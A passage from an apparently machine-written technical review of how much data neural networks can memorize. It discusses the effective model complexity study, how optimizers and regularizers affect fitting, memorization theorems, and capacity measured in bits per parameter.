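| Gradient penalty and higher learning rate added | 3,000 | 95.68% |

When Geiping and colleagues added gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, full-batch descent reached a training loss similar to SGD's, so optimization had caused the earlier difference in fitting. Their successful learning rates started at 0.4, forty times the highest value in the EMC study's range for SGD. The training setups differ too much to compare directly, but a range that suits SGD may work poorly for full-batch descent.

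The checks for a minimum only partly address this worry. A full-batch run that stopped halfway down a slope would fail the gradient check because its gradient would still be large, and one that stopped at a clear saddle point would fail the Hessian check. But a run could pass if it stopped on a long, nearly flat stretch, or if a bad learning rate had led it to a poor minimum.

Full-batch descent does not fall behind SGD on random labels, which is some evidence that it isn't simply undertrained. But networks fit far fewer random labels, so those training sets are smaller and SGD makes fewer updates per epoch. With batches of 100, it makes 200 updates per epoch on 20,000 samples but only 20 on 2,000. The gap in updates between the two methods is therefore smaller on random labels, which could explain why full-batch descent keeps up there. An experiment that matched the number of updates and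 tuned the full-batch recipe separately would settle the question. Until someone runs it, the claim that SGD's minima fit more data is plausible but not secure.

The penalty that Geiping and colleagues added suggests one way in which SGD could really differ. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with step size $\eta$ and $m$ batches per epoch behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} \|\nabla L_b(w)\|^2$$

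where $L$ is the loss on all the data and $L_b$ the loss on batch $b$. For full-batch descent the extra term is just $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$. Suppose there are two samples and one parameter, and the loss has slope 3 on one sample and −3 on the other. The average slope is zero, so full-batch descent has no reason to move. With batches of one sample, SGD incurs a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{8}(9 + 9) = 2.25\eta$, which pushes it toward points where both slopes are small. Such points usually fit both samples well.

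This mechanism should also help with random labels, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw no advantage there, so it can't fully explain their result.

### Regularizers

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested three explicit regularizers on CNNs trained on ImageNet-20MS. Weight decay and label smoothing lowered EMC. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improved generalization without lowering EMC, even on random labels.

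With weight decay, the lowest total of loss and penalty can leave some samples misclassified if fitting them would take large weights. How much weight decay lowers EMC must depend on its strength, since a strong enough penalty would stop a network from fitting anything. Label smoothing changes the target probabilities. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for every other class, instead of 1 and 0. A network could meet these targets and still classify every sample correctly. But meeting them is harder than classifying correctly, which only requires the right class to have the highest probability, and a network near its limit may not have enough capacity to do it.

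SAM looks for parameters whose whole neighborhood has low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the neighborhood. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues explain the difference by saying that SAM finds different minima of the loss function without changing the function itself. This is slightly oversimplified, because SAM also changes the objective, from the loss at a point to the worst loss in the neighborhood around it. The measurement is still the study's best evidence that training can favor flat, well-generalizing minima without reducing capacity. Unlike the comparison of SGD with full-batch descent, it does not depend on how many updates fit into an epoch.

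### Does generalization need a particular optimizer?

Wilson argues that deep learning can generalize without the biases of stochastic optimization. As a network grows, he says, the parameter settings that fit the data and generalize well come to vastly outnumber those that fit the data and generalize badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will find one that generalizes. He cites Geiping and colleagues, as well as *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, in which Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws random parameters until a draw fits every training sample. With small training sets, it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

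Guess-and-check only works far below a network's EMC. If all labelings were equally likely, fitting 16 images in two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and each additional image would double that number. The guess-and-check results are therefore about which solution a method finds when there are many, while EMC depends on what happens when solutions run out.

Even for small training sets, the evidence is divided. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, and found that guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues then proved a similar result for matrix factorization, a simplified network that learns one matrix as a product of several. With linear, tanh or sine activations,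 widening the network makes guess-and-check generalize worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Gradient descent is known to generalize well in such problems. With linear activations, making the network deeper instead brings guess-and-check toward perfect generalization.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favorable result for ReLU networks. They consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ with parameters drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit $n$ samples. If a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, can explain the data, then with high probability the error rate on new data is at most of order

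$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a small network corresponds to an enormous volume of settings of the large one, all computing nearly the same function. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters. The guarantee still weakens in proportion to $W$, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem about wide factorizations.

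Wilson's view that training doesn't need noise is well supported, since Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's results without it. Whether training can also work without gradient descent seems to depend on the network's width, depth and activation function.

### Different solutions or different speeds

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that optimizers differ in which minima they find as well as in how fast they converge. Later work supports the claim that different optimizers find different solutions, but gives less support for the claim that the optimizer changes how much data a network can fit.

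*Muon* is a recent optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit and equalizes the strength of an update across the matrix's different directions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that Muon and sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, reach different solutions when they fit a linear map to one sample. For example, suppose the input is (3, 1) and the target is 4. Of the weights that fit this sample exactly, sign descent converges to (1, 1), which has the smallest maximum entry, and Muon converges to (1.2, 0.4), which has the smallest length. The two optimizers fit the same data but learn different functions. For a new input (1, 3), sign descent's weights give 4 and Muon's give 2.4.

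Optimizers can also differ in how they learn features. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns them one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at an equal rate. SGD's order biases it toward simple solutions, which can help when some features are misleading.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer changes a model's "effective expressivity", the set of functions that training can reach, which EMC is one way to measure. They trained small MLPs on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with its pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW from the same starting parameters, and their internal features occupied fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues believe that gradient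 descent wastes capacity by moving parameters more than necessary. In the EMC study, Shampoo did not fit more random labels than SGD, which may count against this explanation. But learning tasks in succession is a different problem, and saving capacity may matter more there.

Much of what looks like a difference in capacity is a difference in training speed. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson and Goldblum, trained a language model of 30 million parameters with SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon, tuning each optimizer separately at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. All four reached a similar loss at the smallest batch sizes, and the differences grew with batch size. Large batches allow fewer updates for the same amount of computation, so each update has to be larger, and simple optimizers work poorly with large updates. These runs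 stopped well short of convergence, so they don't measure capacity, but they show how easily batch size can distort a comparison of optimizers.

Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, showed mathematically that an optimizer can learn faster without eventually storing more. Their model stores pairs of random vectors, such as codes for countries and their capitals, in a matrix with $d^2$ parameters. The pairings are arbitrary, like random labels, and some occur much more often than others, with frequencies proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for the $i$-th most common pair. After one update on the full distribution of pairs, gradient descent has stored about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ pairs and Muon about $d^{1 + 1/(2\alpha)}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10 pairs against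 10,000. With further updates, in a simplified version of the training, both approach the same limit of about $d^2$, or one million pairs.

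## Why networks fit fewer samples than they have parameters

A network may fit fewer samples than it has parameters because no setting of its parameters fits more, or because training fails to find the settings that do. Theorems on memorization show that networks can in principle fit far more than one arbitrary label per parameter, so the first explanation is unlikely to hold in general.

### What the parameters could represent

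The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies $d$ inputs by $d$ weights, adds the products and picks one of two classes by the sign of the sum. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which it can divide $N$ points into two classes. If every $d$ of the points are linearly independent, the number is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

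out of $2^N$ possible labelings. Up to $N = d$ the two numbers are equal, so the classifier can fit any labels. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of the labelings: for three weights and six points, $2(1 + 5 + 10) = 32$ out of 64. With many weights, the chance of fitting random labels drops steeply around that point. A classifier with 1,000 weights can fit 2,000 randomly labeled samples on average, with a standard deviation of only about 45. Linear regression with 1,000 coefficients stops at 1,000 samples, because it has to reproduce the exact value of every label, while a classifier only has to land on the right side of zero. (The usual reference for this theorem is an article that Cover published in 1965.)

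Zhang and colleagues prove that $2n + d$ weights suffice for a network with a hidden layer to fit $n$ samples, using a construction that can be worked out by hand. The first $d$ weights define a direction along which the samples have distinct positions $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. Each of $n$ hidden units has a threshold $b_j$ just below $x_j$ and outputs $\max(x - b_j, 0)$, so sample $j$ activates only the first $j$ units. The output weights can therefore be set in order, each fitting one label without changing the network's output on earlier samples. For positions 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1, the output weights are 2, −6 and 10. This construction uses about two parameters per sample, so it doesn't beat the rule of thumb.

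Deeper networks do. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between

$$c\,W L \log(W/L) \quad\text{and}\quad C\,W L \log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. Apart from those constants, the best such network can produce every labeling of a set of inputs that outnumbers its parameters by a factor of $L \log W$. VC dimension only requires one favorable set of inputs, though, and a training set is seldom the most favorable one.

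Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, removed most of that restriction. They proved that for any $N$ labeled points of bounded size that are at least some distance $\delta$ apart, a ReLU network with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can label all of them correctly, provided the dimension of the points grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$. A hundred times as many samples then need only about ten times as many parameters. Some condition like the minimum distance is necessary, because memorizing arbitrary sets of $N$ points takes a number of parameters proportional to $N$, as Sontag proved in a result they cite.

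Their network is 12 units wide and extremely deep, and it packs many samples into single weights. It projects the inputs onto a line and divides the line into intervals. For each interval, the binary digits of one weight encode the positions of the samples there, and the digits of another encode their labels. In decimal form, the weight 0.3714 could hold the labels 3, 7, 1 and 4. Later layers read the digits one group at a time, compare each stored position with the input, and output the matching label.

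Such weights need a great many digits, roughly $\sqrt{N}$ bits each, and Vardi and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. With $B$ bits per parameter, a fixed architecture with $W$ parameters has at most $2^{WB}$ settings. There are $10^n$ ways to label $n$ samples with ten classes, so a network that can fit all of them must satisfy

$$n \leq \frac{WB}{\log_2 10}$$

For 32-bit parameters that allows about 9.6 samples per parameter.

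In theory, therefore, some networks can fit more samples than they have parameters, even at ordinary precision. The theorems concern the best network of a given size, and a particular two-layer CNN may have a lower limit. Still, because the theoretical limit is so far above one sample per parameter, the shortfall is more likely to come from training and from how an architecture turns parameters into functions.

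### What training can reach

A linear classifier can be trained to fit as many samples as its parameters allow, because the perceptron rule, which adjusts the weights after each mistake, finds a separating surface in a finite number of steps whenever one exists.

Guarantees for deeper networks are weaker. Vardi and colleagues left open whether gradient descent or SGD can memorize $N$ samples with far fewer than $N$ parameters. They cite two papers by Daniely, from 2019 and 2020, on memorization with almost no overparameterization, the second of which uses gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. In the associative-memory model of Kim and colleagues, gradient descent approached about one stored pair per parameter. In theory, then, gradient descent can fit close to one sample per parameter in idealized settings, but only up to constants and logarithmic factors, which could easily be as large as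 the shortfall.

Evidence also suggests that training doesn't find solutions like the digit-packing network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions according to which units are active, and the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network with random initial parameters has far fewer regions on average, at most about the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, however deep it is. In their experiments, the number stayed near that level during training, even on memorization tasks. Reading digits out of a weight requires a function that folds the line over and over, and such a function has exponentially many pieces.

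Finding these solutions through training would also be undesirable. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) note that a randomized algorithm can construct the $\sqrt{N}$-parameter networks in polynomial time. But they prove that, for almost any data distribution, some networks of this size memorize the training set and fail to generalize.

### Subspace training and 8-bit networks

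Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the parameterization of their CNNs. In *subspace training*, a method designed for compressing networks, the full parameter vector $w$ depends on a much shorter vector $z$:

$$w = w_0 + Pz$$

Shwartz-Ziv et al. write a network's parameters as $w = w_0 + Pz$, where $w_0$ holds the initial parameters and $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and they train only $z$. If $w$ has a million entries and $z$ has 10,000, changing any entry of $z$ shifts all million parameters. Training this way significantly raised parameter efficiency on both real and random labels, so better generalization can't be the only reason for the gain. They conclude that standard networks waste parameters.

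The conclusion is fair if a network's size is measured by the number of values learned in training, but less fair for memory or computation, because the network still uses all one million parameters when it runs.

Their other attempt reduced the precision. They trained CNNs with 8-bit parameters instead of 32-bit ones, but with four times as many, so that the total storage was the same. On random labels such a network fitted about one sample for every four parameters. At 3.32 bits per random ten-class label, that makes

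$$\frac{3.32}{4} \approx 0.83 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

or about a tenth of the 8 bits available.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues describe this as closing the gap "on a per-bit basis", since four 8-bit parameters take as much storage as one 32-bit parameter. This mostly changes the measure, from labels per parameter to labels per bit, rather than the network. If a 32-bit CNN of the same width also fits about one random label per four parameters, lowering the precision hasn't changed how many labels the network can fit. The experiment is good evidence that most of the 32 bits weren't needed to fit the labels, but weak evidence that quantization makes networks more flexible.

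### Measuring capacity in bits

Capacity can be measured more directly in language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Nothing about one string helps to predict another, so if the trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from information it has stored about that string. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training set, repeated this with larger sets until the total stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

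Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, which is consistent with the unused bits in the CNN experiment. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

The rule of thumb that a network can fit one sample per parameter looks less arbitrary when expressed in bits. A random label from ten classes carries 3.32 bits, so a CNN that stored as many bits per parameter as these transformers, and used all of them for correct labels, would fit slightly more than one sample per parameter. The 8-bit CNN fit a quarter as many.

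Part of the difference comes from the definitions. EMC requires every label to be right, whereas Morris and colleagues also count partial information. Suppose a network with 1,000 parameters can fit 250 random ten-class labels perfectly, which amounts to 830 bits. Suppose the same network, when trained on 1,000 samples, gets 60% of them right, giving its preferred class a probability of 0.6 and dividing the rest equally among the other nine. By the measure of Morris and colleagues, it now stores about 1.08 bits per sample on average, or 1,080 bits in total, which is more than before. But it fails the EMC test because it gets 400 labels wrong. The tasks differ too, since a CNN has to tell photographs apart before it can attach labels to them.

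However, counting partial information does not guarantee a high figure. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied nearly the same measure to random labels. Their transformers had two layers and one attention head, and the inputs were four-token sequences written like division problems. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) had used a similar task, in which a two-layer transformer memorized a random number from 1 to 512 for each pair of such numbers. They counted 9 bits for each exact match. They also tried training only the layers that encode the inputs and decode the outputs, with everything between them frozen at random values.

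In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the memorization capacity of adapters, which are small sets of trained parameters attached to a frozen model. LoRA, the most common method, trains only two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 32,000 parameters instead of a million. The study used the random strings of Morris and colleagues and a base model with 2.2 million parameters.

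| Measurement | Trained part | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | Whole CNN, 8-bit | 0.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whole transformer, 16-bit | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whole transformer, 32-bit | 3.83 |
| Song and Ye | Whole transformer | 0.785 |
| Zhong and Andreas | Whole transformer | 2.88 |
| Zhong and Andreas | Input and output layers only | 0.41 |
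| Tan and colleagues | Whole transformer | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |

Song and Ye's figure is close to that of the 8-bit CNN, but this is probably a coincidence because the networks and the scoring differ so much. Comparing it with Zhong and Andreas's figure is more informative, because both studies trained two-layer transformers on arbitrary labels for short sequences of tokens, yet their results differ by a factor of more than three. Even small transformers don't seem to share a single number of bits per parameter, and differences in training are an obvious possible explanation.

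Song and Ye's own data show how training time could hold a measurement down. They measured how many epochs a network needed to get 99% of random labels right, and found that it depended on $f$, the size of the dataset in bits as a fraction of the network's estimated capacity:

$$T \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

At a tenth of capacity this gives about 37 epochs, and at half of capacity about 3,100. They fitted the curve only up to $f = 0.51$. If CNNs behave similarly, an EMC search slows down greatly as it nears the limit, and ten epochs without progress may be too short a wait. Tan and colleagues found a milder slowdown. Their measured capacities were 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, and they were still rising slowly.

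The adapters also show how much the parameterization matters when the number of trained parameters stays the same. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the fully connected layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03. An adapter on a base model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the base model's output scores were so small that no adapter could give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

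Training fewer numbers inside a larger frozen network raised efficiency in the CNNs but lowered the storage per trained number in the transformers, slightly for large adapters and drastically for the input and output layers. This may be because the random projection used in the CNNs spreads each trained number over the whole network, while an adapter does not. But efficiency was measured with EMC in the CNNs and with stored bits in the transformers, and nobody has measured both on the same network.

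### Why more classes made random labels easier to fit

If a network can store only a fixed number of bits, it should fit half as many random labels from 100 classes as from ten. But in the class-merging experiment on CIFAR-100, networks fit more randomly labeled samples when there were more classes.

The larger output layer may partly explain why networks fit more samples when there are more classes. Networks usually have one output per class, so extra classes add parameters. A CNN with two layers of 16 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, has about 2,900 parameters for ten classes and 4,500 for 100. But a label chosen from 100 classes holds twice as much information as one chosen from ten, so at a constant number of bits per parameter the network should fit about a quarter fewer samples with 100 classes. The output layer therefore can't explain a rise by itself. A network that fits more samples with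 100 classes is storing more than twice as much information, so lack of capacity wasn't what limited it with ten.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues put this down to the network's preference for correct labels, which conflicts with giving unlike images the same label. (For real labels, where more classes made fitting harder, they give the opposite, bit-based reason that the network must encode more about each sample.)

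The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because random labels also require networks to separate similar images. Going from ten labels to 100 lowers the chance that two images of different real classes share a label from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that two images of the same real class get different labels from 90% to 99%. More classes help only if grouping unlike images is harder than separating similar ones, and the experiment with noise images suggests it isn't. Noise images are all unlike one another, and random labels group them too, yet networks fitted more of them than of randomly labeled photographs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues could reply that a network's inductive biases concern the content of real images, which noise lacks. Repeating the class-count experiment on noise, with the number of parameters held constant, would test that reply. If their explanation is right, the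 advantage of more classes should disappear.
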